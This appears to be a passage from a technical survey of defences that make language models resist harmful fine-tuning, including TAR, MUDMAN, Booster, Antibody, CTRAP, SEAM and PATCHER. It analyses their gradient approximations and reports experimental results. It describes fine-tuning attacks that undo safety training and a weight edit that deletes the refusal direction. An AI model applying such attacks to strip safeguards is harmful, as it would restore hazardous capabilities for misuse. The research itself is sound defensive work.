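In TAR the two losses differ, since the attacker minimises prediction error and the defender maximises entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried giving the defender the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, capped so that it would not diverge. According to the expansion, this choice should make the first-order estimate better behaved, but it worked less well than the entropy loss. The attacker's loss rose only at the start of the simulated attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered. With the entropy loss, the defender eventually blocked the attacker at every step. In this comparison, a suitable objective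 mattered more than a well-behaved estimate of its gradient.

The expansion assumes plain gradient descent, and Nichol and colleagues caution that it holds only when the step size multiplied by the number of steps is small. A 64-step attack can easily make that product too large. If each step removes 1% of the remaining change to the weights, the linear approximation predicts that 36% of the change remains after 64 steps, while the true figure is 53%.

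### Where the updates settle

With a single attack and no other loss, omitting the Jacobian does not change where training can stop. The first-order estimate is ∇L_def(θ_K), and the exact meta-gradient is that vector multiplied by the transposed attack Jacobian. Unless the attack completely erases changes along some direction, one is zero exactly when the other is. The stopping points differ once the defender adds gradients from several sources, because the Jacobian would have scaled each one differently. Every practical defence combines gradients in this way, if only by adding a loss that preserves general ability.

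Suppose a model has one weight, x, and an attack halves it. The defender wants the attacked weight to be 1, so the post-attack loss is ½(x/2 − 1)². Preserving general ability adds a loss of ¼x². The exact gradient of the total loss is zero at x = 2/3, where the total is 0.333. The first-order estimate of that gradient is zero at x = 1, where the total is 0.375 and the general-ability loss is more than twice as large. The attack halves every change the defender makes to x, but the first-order estimate is calculated as if the whole change survived.

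If the model had only one weight, a defender could correct this error by giving more importance to general ability. In a large model, the attack shrinks some changes to the weights, preserves others and amplifies the rest, so no single adjustment corrects the error in every direction. Tuning the balance between the two losses, which most developers do anyway, can still compensate for an overall error of scale.

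Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analysed how close to zero each method can bring the exact meta-gradient in the general version of this problem, where a model has to adapt to many tasks. With enough data and iterations, full MAML can make it as small as desired. For first-order MAML, they guarantee only that it falls to a level proportional to ηLσ, where η is the learning rate of the inner step, L is the largest curvature of any task's loss, and σ measures how much the gradients differ between tasks. Larger batches do not lower this level, which approaches zero only as the inner steps become tiny or the tasks become identical.

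The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model takes a single inner step on each task, and the inner and outer losses measure the same task.
- The inner learning rate is at most 1/(10L), so the step changes any small displacement of the weights by no more than a tenth.
- The gradient and the Hessian of each task's loss change at a bounded rate as the weights move.
- Gradients vary by a bounded amount between tasks, and gradients and Hessians do so between data samples.
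- The post-adaptation loss has a lower limit.

The floor in the guarantee could come from the proof rather than the method, so Fallah and colleagues also worked out a case with quadratic losses. Even with exact gradients and every task included in every update, first-order MAML converged to a different point from the true solution. The true solution weights each task by the square of its factor I − ηH, once for the inner step and once for the Jacobian. First-order MAML drops the Jacobian, so it uses the factor only once. In a small test on matrix factorisation, the first-order method levelled off at a higher error than full MAML when the tasks differed, but performed about equally well when the tasks were similar and the gradients noisy.

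These results do not directly apply to tamper resistance. TAR simulates 64 steps instead of one and uses different losses for the attacker and the defender. It also trains against attacks on hazardous text while preserving performance on harmless text, and these goals pull the weights in different directions. In the theorem, such differences between tasks raise the floor.

Fallah and colleagues also propose a way to recover the missing term without second derivatives. They evaluate the inner gradient at two points, one slightly to each side of the original weights along the outer gradient. The difference between the two results, divided by the distance between the points, approximates the Hessian-vector product. With one inner step, this takes two extra gradients and restores the guarantee of full MAML. For a 64-step attack, the defender would have to repeat the correction at every point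 on the path, which would require storing or recomputing the path.

### Erasing what the attack reactivates

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason, unrelated to the meta-gradient, why a first-order update could improve resistance. A network's harmful abilities depend on circuits, groups of connected units that work together. Ordinary unlearning may only deactivate these circuits. Inactive units pass back no gradient, so backpropagation cannot then locate the circuits to erase them, but a few steps of fine-tuning can reactivate them. The circuits are active in an attacked copy of the model, so a gradient computed there identifies the weights responsible. The copy's weights correspond one to one with the original's, so the defender can erase the same circuits in the original.

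If this hypothesis is correct, the gradient from the attacked copy is useful because it locates the harmful circuits, and how closely it approximates the derivative of the post-attack loss matters much less.

MUDMAN itself departs further from the meta-gradient than TAR does. It periodically makes a copy of the model, called the adversary, and trains the two side by side. In each round, the defender:

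1. computes a gradient on harmless text, adds it to a running average, and uses that average to update the model;
2. trains the adversary for one step on the data to be unlearned;
3. computes an unlearning gradient at the adversary's weights and scales it to a fixed length;
4. sets to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the running average, and applies the remaining entries to the model.

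The model keeps changing between copies, so the adversary's starting point is soon out of date. The difference between the adversary's weights and the current model's is then not an attack vector in the usual sense, because the adversary did not start from the current model. Sondej and colleagues tried pulling the adversary back towards the model after each round. This helped greatly in one setting but was unreliable across datasets, so they dropped it from the final algorithm.

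The fourth step, called disruption masking, blocks changes that would damage performance on harmless text. This masking and the scaling in the third step together discard the gradient's length and roughly half of its entries.

The experiments tested the method on three language models with between 14 million and about one billion parameters. The abilities to remove were Python programming and molecular biology. Each method went through hundreds of trials with different settings, and each trial ended with a fixed period of retraining on the removed material. The comparison used a modified version of TAR, adapted to the same single-loop design and without its initial safeguard.

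MUDMAN outperformed the adapted TAR in every case, and disruption masking accounted for most of the difference. Taking the unlearning gradient at an adversary's weights helped in most settings. Removing the adversary sometimes improved the result, but never significantly. The adversary clearly helped in a test of the largest model's accuracy on biosecurity questions after retraining. It did not help remove a tendency towards cruelty, and Sondej and colleagues suggest that such tendencies may be "shallower" than knowledge and skills.

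Scaling the gradient also had a large effect in one of the smaller experiments. After retraining on Python, the 14-million-parameter model's loss was 8.5 with scaling and 4.8 without it (higher means better unlearning). Unlearning gradients shrink late in training, and scaling keeps the updates from shrinking with them. If a defence rescales every gradient this way, an error in the length of the first-order estimate would have no effect, but an error in its direction still could.

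Another experiment gives the dormant-circuit hypothesis some support. Sondej and colleagues computed the unlearning gradient only once, on the original model, when the harmful circuits were still active. They then applied this fixed gradient repeatedly, with masking but without an adversary. At first this worked about as well as the full method, even though it could not have approximated a meta-gradient without a simulated attack. It became less effective later in training, apparently because the model had changed too much for the old gradient to show where the remaining circuits were.

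## Defences that simulate a single attack step

When the simulated attack has only one step, the exact meta-gradient contains a single factor, I − ηH_0, and the first-order estimate omits a single Hessian-vector product. This product is simple enough to work out explicitly. Its size and direction depend on whether the simulated step has a fixed length.

### Booster's penalty

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aims to help companies keep models safe after fine-tuning them on customers' data, which may include harmful examples. Huang and colleagues observed that the loss on harmful answers drops quickly when a model trains on harmful data and rises slightly when it trains on film reviews. Booster prepares the model beforehand so that harmful training lowers this loss more slowly.

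As before, write a for the attacker's gradient ∇L_att(θ), and let n = a/|a| be the vector of length one in the same direction. The simulated attack is one step of length α against the gradient, from θ to θ − αn. Booster's penalty is the amount by which this step lowers the attacker's loss:

P(θ) = L_att(θ) − L_att(θ − αn).

The defender minimises L_align(θ) + λP(θ), where L_align is the prediction loss on refusals and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

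To differentiate P exactly, suppose the defender shifts the weights by a small vector ε. The attacker's gradient changes by Hε, where H is the Hessian of L_att at θ. The part of this change that lies along n only alters the gradient's length, and the attacker's step ignores length. The rest turns the step. Write a′ for the attacker's gradient at the end of the step, and a′_⊥ for the part of a′ perpendicular to a. The chain rule then gives

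∇P(θ) = a − a′ + (α/|a|) H a′_⊥.

Huang and colleagues treat the derivative of θ − αn as a constant, which amounts to replacing it with the identity, and this removes the last term. Their update, with learning rate β, is

θ ← θ − β[∇L_align(θ) + λ(a − a′)].

It takes three gradient evaluations, one each for the refusals, a, and a′. On Llama2-7B, this raised safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and GPU memory from 49 to 58 gigabytes.

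### Curvature from two gradients

Although the update contains no second derivatives, it does contain curvature, through the same kind of gradient difference that Fallah and colleagues use in their correction. For any direction v and small distance ε,

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε.

This is a finite-difference Hessian-vector product. It requires one extra gradient evaluation if the defender already has the gradient at θ. Booster's a − a′ is the same kind of difference, but not divided by the step size α. The two points lie α apart along n, so a − a′ ≈ αHn.

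The difference is meaningful only if both gradients are computed on the same data. Gradients from two random batches differ even at identical weights, and for small α this sampling noise would be much larger than the effect of the step. Booster's algorithm uses the same harmful batch for both gradients.

The subtraction also distinguishes Booster from TAR. A defender who only tries to keep the attacker's loss high after the step minimises −L_att(θ − αn). The first-order estimate of this objective's gradient is −a′, which is −a plus a small curvature correction, so training mostly makes the harmful answers less likely before the attack step. In Booster the two large gradients nearly cancel, leaving almost only the curvature term. Huang and colleagues tried the version without subtraction and found that the attacker's loss exploded, after which the model repeated a single word whatever the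 prompt.

### Why a fixed step length matters

For small α, the step lowers the attacker's loss by about α|a|, the step length times the slope, so Booster penalises the length of the attacker's gradient. The gradient of |a| is Hn, so the exact gradient of the penalty is αHn to leading order, and a − a′ matches it to that order.

The omitted term must then be smaller, and the formula shows why. At θ the attacker's gradient has no part perpendicular to itself. After a step of length α it has turned only slightly, so a′_⊥ is itself proportional to α:

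(α/|a|) H a′_⊥ ≈ −(α²/|a|) H (Hn)_⊥.

The omitted term is therefore of order α², while the term Booster keeps is of order α. The attacker already steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so turning the step slightly changes the resulting loss very little.

Without normalisation, the attacker moves by −αa and lowers the loss by about α|a|². The exact gradient of this reduction is 2αHa. The difference of gradients, used as the estimate, is only αHa, because it leaves out the defender's ability to shorten the attacker's step by shrinking a. The estimate therefore has the right direction but half the right length, which doubling λ corrects. The same factor of one half appeared earlier for a defender whose loss is the negative of the attacker's.

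For example, in a model with two weights and L_att = ½x² + 2y², the attacker's gradient at x = 3, y = 1 is (3, 4), which has length 5. For a normalised step with α = 0.1, Booster's estimate is (0.060, 0.320) and the exact gradient is (0.062, 0.313), so the error is about 2%. An unnormalised step of the same length gives the same estimate, but the exact gradient is then (0.119, 0.614), almost twice as long as the estimate.

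The error grows with α. In this example it is 28% of the exact gradient at α = 1 and 97% at α = 2.5, where the step has overshot the minimum in y. In general, the ratio of the omitted term to the kept one is at most about αM/|a|, where M is the largest curvature of the attacker's loss. Booster's approximation is accurate when this bound is well below one, meaning that the attacker's gradient barely changes over the step.

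The condition can become harder to meet as training proceeds. Booster tries to shrink |a|, and if |a| falls while M stays the same, the ratio rises. A defender can check for this with little extra computation, because a and a′ are already available and the angle between them measures how far the gradient has turned. Including the omitted term would take one more gradient evaluation, to estimate H a′_⊥ by finite differences.

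### Booster's results

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers, using λ = 5 and α = 0.1. They trained a LoRA adapter, so θ here means the adapter's weights. They then fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. Most of these were film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 10% were harmful. The harmful score is the share of answers to 1,000 malicious test prompts that a moderation model flags.

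Booster reduced the harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3%, while accuracy on film reviews stayed at about 93%. The best of three other defences reduced the score to 23.7%. On Gemma2-9B, Booster lowered it from 64.3% to 11.2%, and on Qwen2-7B from 25.5% to 1.6%. The protection weakened when the attack used a larger share of harmful data or more examples. With 20% harmful data, the score was 25.5% with Booster and 61.7% without it. With 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, it was 50.9% with Booster and 75.3% without it. When the harmless part of the data consisted of general instructions instead of film reviews, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

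The training curves fit the idea that Booster penalises the slope of the attacker's loss. Ordinary safety training raised the loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. An attack on a Booster model therefore starts closer to the attacker's goal but moves towards it more slowly.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, point out that the alignment, attack and test examples overlap in the harmful dataset used for these experiments. They rebuilt the three sets without overlap and attacked Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on a mix of film reviews and 20% harmful data. Booster's harmful score was 14.3%, compared with 36.3% without a defence, so its benefit does not depend on the overlap.

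Huang and colleagues also varied the step length:

| Step length α | Harmful score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 78.0 |

At α = 0.5 the defence was worse than none. A longer step also strengthens the penalty, which is about λα|a|, but that cannot fully explain the result. With α = 0.1 and λ = 50, the penalty was about twice as strong as with α = 0.5 and λ = 5, yet the harmful score was only 23.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that long steps make training unstable and no longer resemble real fine-tuning. The omitted curvature term could also be responsible, since it grows fastest with α. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because they never computed the exact gradient.

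The results for short steps are more informative. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the relative error of the gradient about ten times smaller, yet the harmful score improved by less than four points. If α = 0.1 already satisfies the condition on αM/|a|, training with the exact gradient would produce almost the same model. In that case, Booster's weakness against larger attacks, including those of Hossain and colleagues, must come mainly from its objective. The penalty describes one short step from the released weights, whereas even the standard test attack takes 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues do not report M or |a|, so this conclusion depends on α = 0.1 being small enough. The good results at α = 0.01 make that plausible but do not prove it.

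### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from the worst small changes to its inputs, leads to nearly the same calculation. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply the idea to changes in the weights. Their defender wants to remove knowledge and has a forget loss, L_f, which is low when the knowledge is gone. The attacker may add any vector δ of length at most ρ to the weights, and the defender minimises the worst result:

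minimise over θ: the maximum of L_f(θ + δ) over |δ| ≤ ρ,

plus a loss that preserves other abilities. This is sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalise by finding regions where the loss is flat.

Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so Fan and colleagues treat the forget loss as linear near θ. The worst perturbation is then a single step of length ρ in the gradient direction, δ = ρv, where v is the unit vector along ∇L_f(θ). The loss after this step is approximately L_f(θ) + ρ|∇L_f(θ)|, and the gradient of this approximation is ∇L_f(θ) + ρH_f v, where H_f is the Hessian of L_f at θ.

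The usual implementation computes the gradient at θ + ρv and applies it to θ, as a first-order estimate does. By the finite-difference formula, that gradient is also ∇L_f(θ) + ρH_f v to leading order. The omitted term is again of order ρ². If δ were the unique worst perturbation, omitting its derivative would cause no error, because the gradient of the maximum would equal the gradient at θ + δ with δ held fixed.

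If the forget loss is the negative of the attacker's loss, the worst-case objective is −L_att(θ − ρn), which equals Booster's penalty minus L_att(θ). Sharpness-aware unlearning then differs from Booster only by a direct push to raise the attacker's loss. Combining this push with Booster's penalty made Huang and colleagues' model collapse. Fan and colleagues instead use negative preference optimisation, a forget loss that weakens the push as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text.

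Sharpness-aware minimisation and related smoothing methods reportedly made unlearned models consistently harder to retrain, on benchmarks for hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text. However, sharpness-aware minimisation optimises for the worst case only within a small ball around the released weights, and a long fine-tuning attack can move the weights outside it.

### Antibody and CTRAP

Antibody's alignment phase, which prepares the model before anyone fine-tunes it, has two parts. The first measures how far the attacker's loss can fall within a distance ρ of the current weights. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the point where the loss is lowest with one normalised step, which makes the measure the same as Booster's penalty. They recompute the penalty's strength, λ, at every update, whereas Huang and colleagues fixed it at 5. With Nguyen and colleagues' formula and settings, λ is 5 minus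 a correction for how much the ordinary safety gradient already flattens the loss.

The second part is a refusal loss evaluated after the same harmful step, L_ref(θ − ρn), so that the model still refuses when its weights have moved towards harm. Nguyen and colleagues state that they do not backpropagate through the step. Write r for ∇L_ref(θ), H_ref for the Hessian of that loss, and r_⊥ for the part of r perpendicular to the attacker's gradient. To first order in ρ, the exact gradient is

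r − ρH_ref n − (ρ/|a|) H r_⊥,

and their update omits the last term. Normalisation does not make this term small, because the refusal gradient need not be parallel to the attacker's. Fixing the step length helps only when the defender's loss and the attacker's loss have parallel gradients, as they do in Booster.

The omission probably does limited damage in Antibody, because the largest term, r, trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, which the defender wants anyway.

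In a test with maths problems and 20% harmful data, ordinary safety training left a harmful score of 23.9%. The flatness penalty lowered it to 13.0%, a weighting scheme during fine-tuning to 4.4%, and the refusal loss to 1.2%. Booster scored 9.1% in the same setting, so the adjustable λ was not an improvement by itself. The weighting scheme requires control over fine-tuning, which a company has when it trains models for customers but loses when it releases the weights.

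CTRAP, by Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), has a different goal: a model that stops working when someone trains it on harmful data. It uses a collapse loss, L_col, which is low when the model answers ordinary dialogue with one fixed word such as "error" over and over. The defender minimises

L_align(θ) + λL_col(θ − αa),

where L_align now covers helpful answers as well as refusals. The harmful step is not normalised. Yi and colleagues do not spell out how they differentiate the second term, but they count three gradient evaluations per update. Those would be the gradients of L_align, of L_att and of L_col after the step, with none left over for a Hessian-vector product.

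On that reading, CTRAP omits a term that matters to its purpose. Write c for ∇L_col(θ) and H_col for the Hessian of L_col. To first order in α, the exact gradient of the collapse term is

c − αH_col a − αHc.

The first term pushes the model to collapse immediately, and the alignment loss has to resist it. The other two make collapse depend on the harmful step, as a trap should. Three gradient evaluations capture only one of these two, −αH_col a. The missing term, −αHc, would turn the attacker's gradient so that following it leads to collapse. Since the two losses curve differently, the missing term generally points in a different direction from the one kept, so increasing λ cannot make up for it.

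CTRAP still lowered harmful scores in tests. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-9B on between 100 and 500 purely harmful examples. The average harmful score was 5.2% with CTRAP, 39.0% with Booster and 39.4% with ordinary safety training. On Llama2-7B with 500 examples, the score reached 30.7% with CTRAP, against 52.6% with ordinary safety training. Yi and colleagues did not try the full gradient, so we cannot tell whether the missing term would have helped there.

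### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, also build a model that breaks under harmful training, but their defence, SEAM, keeps both curvature terms. Let b be the gradient of the loss on harmless data. When a · b is negative, a small step towards harm makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

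c = (a · b) / (|a||b|),

where c is now a number between −1 and 1. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, so the defender can lower it only by turning them.

SEAM never moves the weights along a simulated attack. Its loss describes the effect of one infinitely small step, so there is no attack Jacobian to leave out. The loss already contains gradients, however, so its own gradient contains Hessians. Let â and b̂ be the unit vectors along a and b, and let H_a and H_b be the two Hessians. The exact gradient is

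∇c = H_a(b̂ − câ)/|a| + H_b(â − cb̂)/|b|.

The first term turns the harmful gradient and the second turns the harmless one. Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian-vector product with a finite difference. They compute a and b at the current weights, then a again after a small move ε(b̂ − câ) and b again after a small move ε(â − cb̂). The estimate is

[a(θ + ε(b̂ − câ)) − a(θ)] / (ε|a|) + [b(θ + ε(â − cb̂)) − b(θ)] / (ε|b|).

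They prove that its distance from the exact gradient is at most

(ε/2)(L_a/|a| + L_b/|b|) + terms of order ε²,

where L_a and L_b limit how fast each Hessian changes near the current weights. Unlike the bias of the first-order estimate, this error vanishes as ε approaches zero. An intermediate step of the proof contains an additional factor of 1 − c², which the final bound drops, so the estimate improves as the gradients approach exact opposition.

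ε cannot be arbitrarily small, because subtracting two almost equal gradients and dividing by a tiny number magnifies rounding errors. Wang and colleagues tested several values of ε by training with the cosine loss alone. At 10⁻⁶, and at 10⁻² or above, the model either lost ability before any attack or resisted collapse under attack. They chose 10⁻³. Their experiment is rare in keeping the objective fixed and varying only the accuracy of its gradient, and it shows that a sufficiently bad estimate can spoil a defence.

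The full method adds a loss that makes harmful answers less likely and another that trains the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, which lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks from 51.6% to 50.8%. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at five learning rates, repeating each attack with 20 random seeds. The harmful score is the average output of a harmfulness classifier.

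| Attacker's learning rate | Harmful score, original (%) | Harmful score, SEAM (%) | General accuracy, original (%) | General accuracy, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

At the lowest learning rate, the model kept most of its abilities and its refusals. At the two highest learning rates, it produced strings of disconnected words, which the classifier labels as harmless.

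The cosine loss caused the collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attacks left general accuracy largely intact. When they reduced its weight a hundredfold, the attack at 10⁻⁴ produced a harmful score of 67.5% with general accuracy at 47.3%, so the model was harmful and still usable. The cosine loss also roughly tripled the training time.

SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that, without fine-tuning, edits the weights to delete the internal direction associated with refusal. It succeeded on 98% of prompts against SEAM and 99% against the original model.

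## Shortened attacks, truncated backpropagation and reused attacks

A single attack step is easy to differentiate, but real attackers take hundreds or thousands. A defender who wants to simulate longer attacks can save computation in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- A shortened attack has fewer steps than the real one. The defender might simulate 8 steps instead of 64 and backpropagate through all 8. The gradient is then exact, but for a different objective.
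- Truncated backpropagation simulates all 64 steps but goes back through only some of them, usually the last few. The objective is right and the gradient is biased.
- Reuse means simulating the 64 steps once and applying the resulting attack vector to many of the defender's updates. The vector is correct for the first update and then goes out of date.

"K steps" can mean the length of the attack or the number of steps the defender backpropagates through. Below, K is always the length of the attack and m is the number of steps in the backward pass. Defences can combine shortened attacks, truncated backpropagation and reused attacks. TAR uses a shortened attack and a first-order estimate, which backpropagates through no attack steps, so m = 0. PATCHER, a defence from 2026, adds attack reuse.

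### The bias of truncated backpropagation

Shaban and colleagues analysed truncation for a general problem, in which some quantity φ, such as a learning rate, influences a training run of K steps. Let A_t = I − ηH_(t−1) be the Jacobian of step t, let B_t be the direct effect of φ on the weights at step t, and let g be the gradient of the final loss at the final weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to φ has one term for each point at which φ enters:

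B_0A_1A_2⋯A_K g + B_1A_2⋯A_K g + ⋯ + B_(K−1)A_K g + B_K g.

Truncating to m steps keeps the last m terms. Every dropped term contains at least m of the factors A_t. Suppose the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction, and the learning rate is at most the reciprocal of the largest curvature. Each factor then shrinks a vector to at most 1 − ημ of its length. Summing the dropped terms as a geometric series gives

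error ≤ (1 − ημ)^m × |g| × M_B / (ημ),

where M_B is the size of the largest dropped B_t. The bias therefore decays exponentially in m. With ημ = 0.1, every ten additional steps of backpropagation cut the bound by about 65%. Early influences on the run hardly matter because convergence erases them.

Shaban and colleagues trained a digit classifier for 100 steps on 5,000 images, half of them with wrong labels, while learning how much weight to give each image. Backpropagating through only the last step gave a test accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 88.1% for the last five steps and 88.3% for all 100.

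Another experiment compares truncation with shortening. The model had to learn new handwritten characters from one example each, in 50 training steps. Running all 50 steps but backpropagating through only one reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for full backpropagation, and each update took less than a fifth of the time. With three times as many updates, this one-step truncation reached 97.7%. Shortening the training run itself to a single step reached 96.6% with the same number of updates.

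The exponential decay depends on the loss being strongly convex throughout the run. If it is strongly convex only near the end, the proven bound for a K-step run truncated to m steps grows by a factor of 2^(K−m+1), which is about 10¹⁷ when K is 64 and m is 8. In the character experiment, the error decayed exponentially only with a regulariser, a penalty that pulled the weights towards learned values.

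### Why the result does not carry over to released weights

In a defence, φ is the original weights, which enter only at the start of the attack. B_0 is therefore the identity, and every other B_t is zero. The sum reduces to its first term, A_1A_2⋯A_K g. Truncation always drops this term, so a defender who applied the method unchanged would get a gradient of exactly zero.

The bound still holds here, but only because it limits absolute error. If the attacker's loss is strongly convex, the exact meta-gradient is at most (1 − ημ)^K times as long as g, so an estimate of zero has a small absolute error even though it gives the defender no direction in which to move.

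To keep a path back to the original weights, the defender has to replace the skipped factors with the identity:

∇F(θ) ≈ (I − ηH_(K−m)) ⋯ (I − ηH_(K−1)) ∇L_def(θ_K).

The defender backpropagates from θ_K to θ_(K−m) and uses the resulting gradient to update θ, as though the first K − m steps had added a constant to the weights. Setting m = 0 gives the first-order estimate, and m = K gives the exact gradient.

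In between, accuracy improves slowly. Take a 64-step attack and a direction of constant curvature with ηh = 0.01, so that each step removes 1% of any change the defender makes:

| Steps backpropagated (m) | Share of the change that the estimate assumes will survive (%) | Relative error of the gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 8 | 92 | 76 |
| 32 | 72 | 38 |
| 56 | 57 | 8 |
| 64 | 53 | 0 |

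The relative error is (1 − ηh)^(−(K−m)) − 1, so it depends on the number of skipped steps. It is small only when the defender backpropagates through most of the attack.

Truncation also saves only a modest amount of memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model attacked with Adam, backpropagating through eight steps requires storing eight states, or 768 gigabytes. Checkpointing every eighth step needs about twice that and gives the exact gradient, although the defender has to rerun the attack. None of the defences described so far uses truncation with m above zero.

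Shaban and colleagues also found that truncation can converge to the wrong point if the outer loss depends on φ itself as well as on the trained weights. This problem applies to defences, because a defender's loss for preserving general ability depends directly on the original weights. When they added a penalty on φ to a two-dimensional example, one-step truncation settled at a worse solution, though longer backward passes quickly reduced the discrepancy.

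### The length of the simulated attack

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each one for 1,000 steps on held-out biosecurity text. In every case the attacker's loss plateaued before it dropped. Longer simulated attacks made the plateau higher and longer.

The protection also lasted longer than the simulated attacks. TAR trains the model toward maximum-entropy predictions, and when the 64-step version was attacked, its predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack overcame an ordinary unlearning method in under 20 steps.

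TAR uses the first-order estimate, so lengthening the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps also increases the number of omitted Jacobian factors from 8 to 64. Resistance still improved, so over this range the benefit of a more realistic objective outweighed any harm from a less accurate gradient. However, TAR averages gradients from several points along each attack, and a longer attack supplies more of them, which may explain part of the improvement. Henderson and colleagues also found that deeper simulation helped MLAC, which uses exact gradients.

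Zloczower and colleagues conclude that protection has to hold at larger training budgets than those used to build it, because an attacker can still train for longer.

### Short-horizon bias

Automatic tuning of learning rates has the same difficulty. Tuning over a full training run takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually judge a learning rate by the loss after a few hundred steps or fewer. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) showed that this favours learning rates that are far too small.

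They explain the bias with a quadratic loss whose gradients are noisy. In directions of high curvature, noise repeatedly moves the weights away from the minimum. Lowering the learning rate shrinks these fluctuations and reduces the loss at once, but it also slows progress in directions of low curvature, where training needs many large steps. A short horizon includes the immediate drop in loss but not the later effect of slower progress. In a 1,000-dimensional example, choosing the best learning rate one step at a time led to a final loss of 63.9 after 250 steps, while a schedule optimised for the whole run reached 4.25. The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature, and the two schedules coincided when the noise was removed.

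In a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, a schedule tuned for 100 steps also left the training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned for all 20,000 steps did. Wu and colleagues used exact meta-gradients, so the short-horizon objective alone caused the failure.

A similar bias can arise even without noise when a defender chooses starting weights instead of learning rates. Suppose the attacker's loss has one sharply curved direction, with ηh = 0.05, and one nearly flat direction, with ηh = 0.001. After 8 attack steps, 66% of a change along the sharp direction and 99% of a change along the flat direction survive, so both directions look reasonable for a defence. After 500 steps, nothing measurable survives along the sharp direction, but 61% survives along the flat one. A 64-step simulation is long enough to show the difference, with survival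 rates of 4% and 94%.

The exact meta-gradient therefore favours the flat direction. A defender who uses the first-order estimate can still respond to a 64-step attack, but only by making larger changes where the attack has undone earlier ones. In the sharp direction, the original change would have to be about 27 times larger to leave the attacked copy in the same place, and a change that large is likely to damage general ability.

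Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Meta-Learning with Continual Trajectory Shifting*, directly observed short-horizon bias in learned starting weights. They searched for starting weights from which a model could learn eight artificial tasks, each with two adjustable parameters. Starting weights optimised for 25 training steps performed poorly even when the model then trained for 100. On real image datasets, results kept improving as the simulated training lengthened to 1,000 steps.

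Longer simulations also made the search harder, because the outcome became more sensitive to the starting point and the objective developed many poor local minima. Shin and colleagues found that it helped to start with short simulations and lengthen them gradually. They wanted models to learn quickly, but a defender could use the same schedule.

### Keeping an attack up to date by shifting it

Shin and colleagues mainly wanted to make long simulations practical. With ten tasks and 1,000 training steps for each, a conventional method takes 10,000 gradient steps before it updates the starting weights once. Their method updates the starting weights after every training step and adds the same change to the partly trained copies, which then continue training from their updated weights.

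If the starting weights move by a small vector Δ, the final weights of a copy trained from the new start would move by about JΔ, where J is the Jacobian of the training run. Adding Δ to the already trained copy instead treats J as the identity, as the first-order estimate does. Shin and colleagues estimate that J differs from the identity by order ηhk after k steps, where η is the learning rate and h is the maximum curvature. Errors from successive shifts accumulate, so the total error grows with k². They confirmed by measurement that the error rises sharply in long runs.

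The method nevertheless outperformed earlier first-order methods. Removing the shift, or shifting in a random direction, eliminated the advantage. Shin and colleagues suggest that the early updates matter most for avoiding poor local minima, and the approximation is still accurate at that stage.

First-order MAML did much worse in the same comparison. It uses only the gradient at the last training step, which can carry very little information once the model has learned the task. This is less of a problem for a defender, because the defender's loss is normally high after a successful attack and still has a useful gradient.

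LookSAM, a method for sharpness-aware minimisation introduced in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), reuses information in another way. It computes the full sharpness-aware gradient only every few updates. In between, it adds a stored component to the ordinary gradient to steer training towards flat regions. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) criticises the fixed interval, arguing that sharpness matters more at some stages of training than at others. The same objection applies to any defence that refreshes its attacks on a fixed schedule.

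### PATCHER

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* applies reuse to tamper resistance. Its algorithm, PATCHER, alternates between attack and defence. In each of 15 rounds, the defender:

1. copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 300 AdamW steps;
2. subtracts the current weights from the attacked weights to obtain the attack vector v;
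3. makes 1,000 updates to the model with v held fixed.

The updates minimise

w L_def(θ + v) + (1 − w) L_def(θ),

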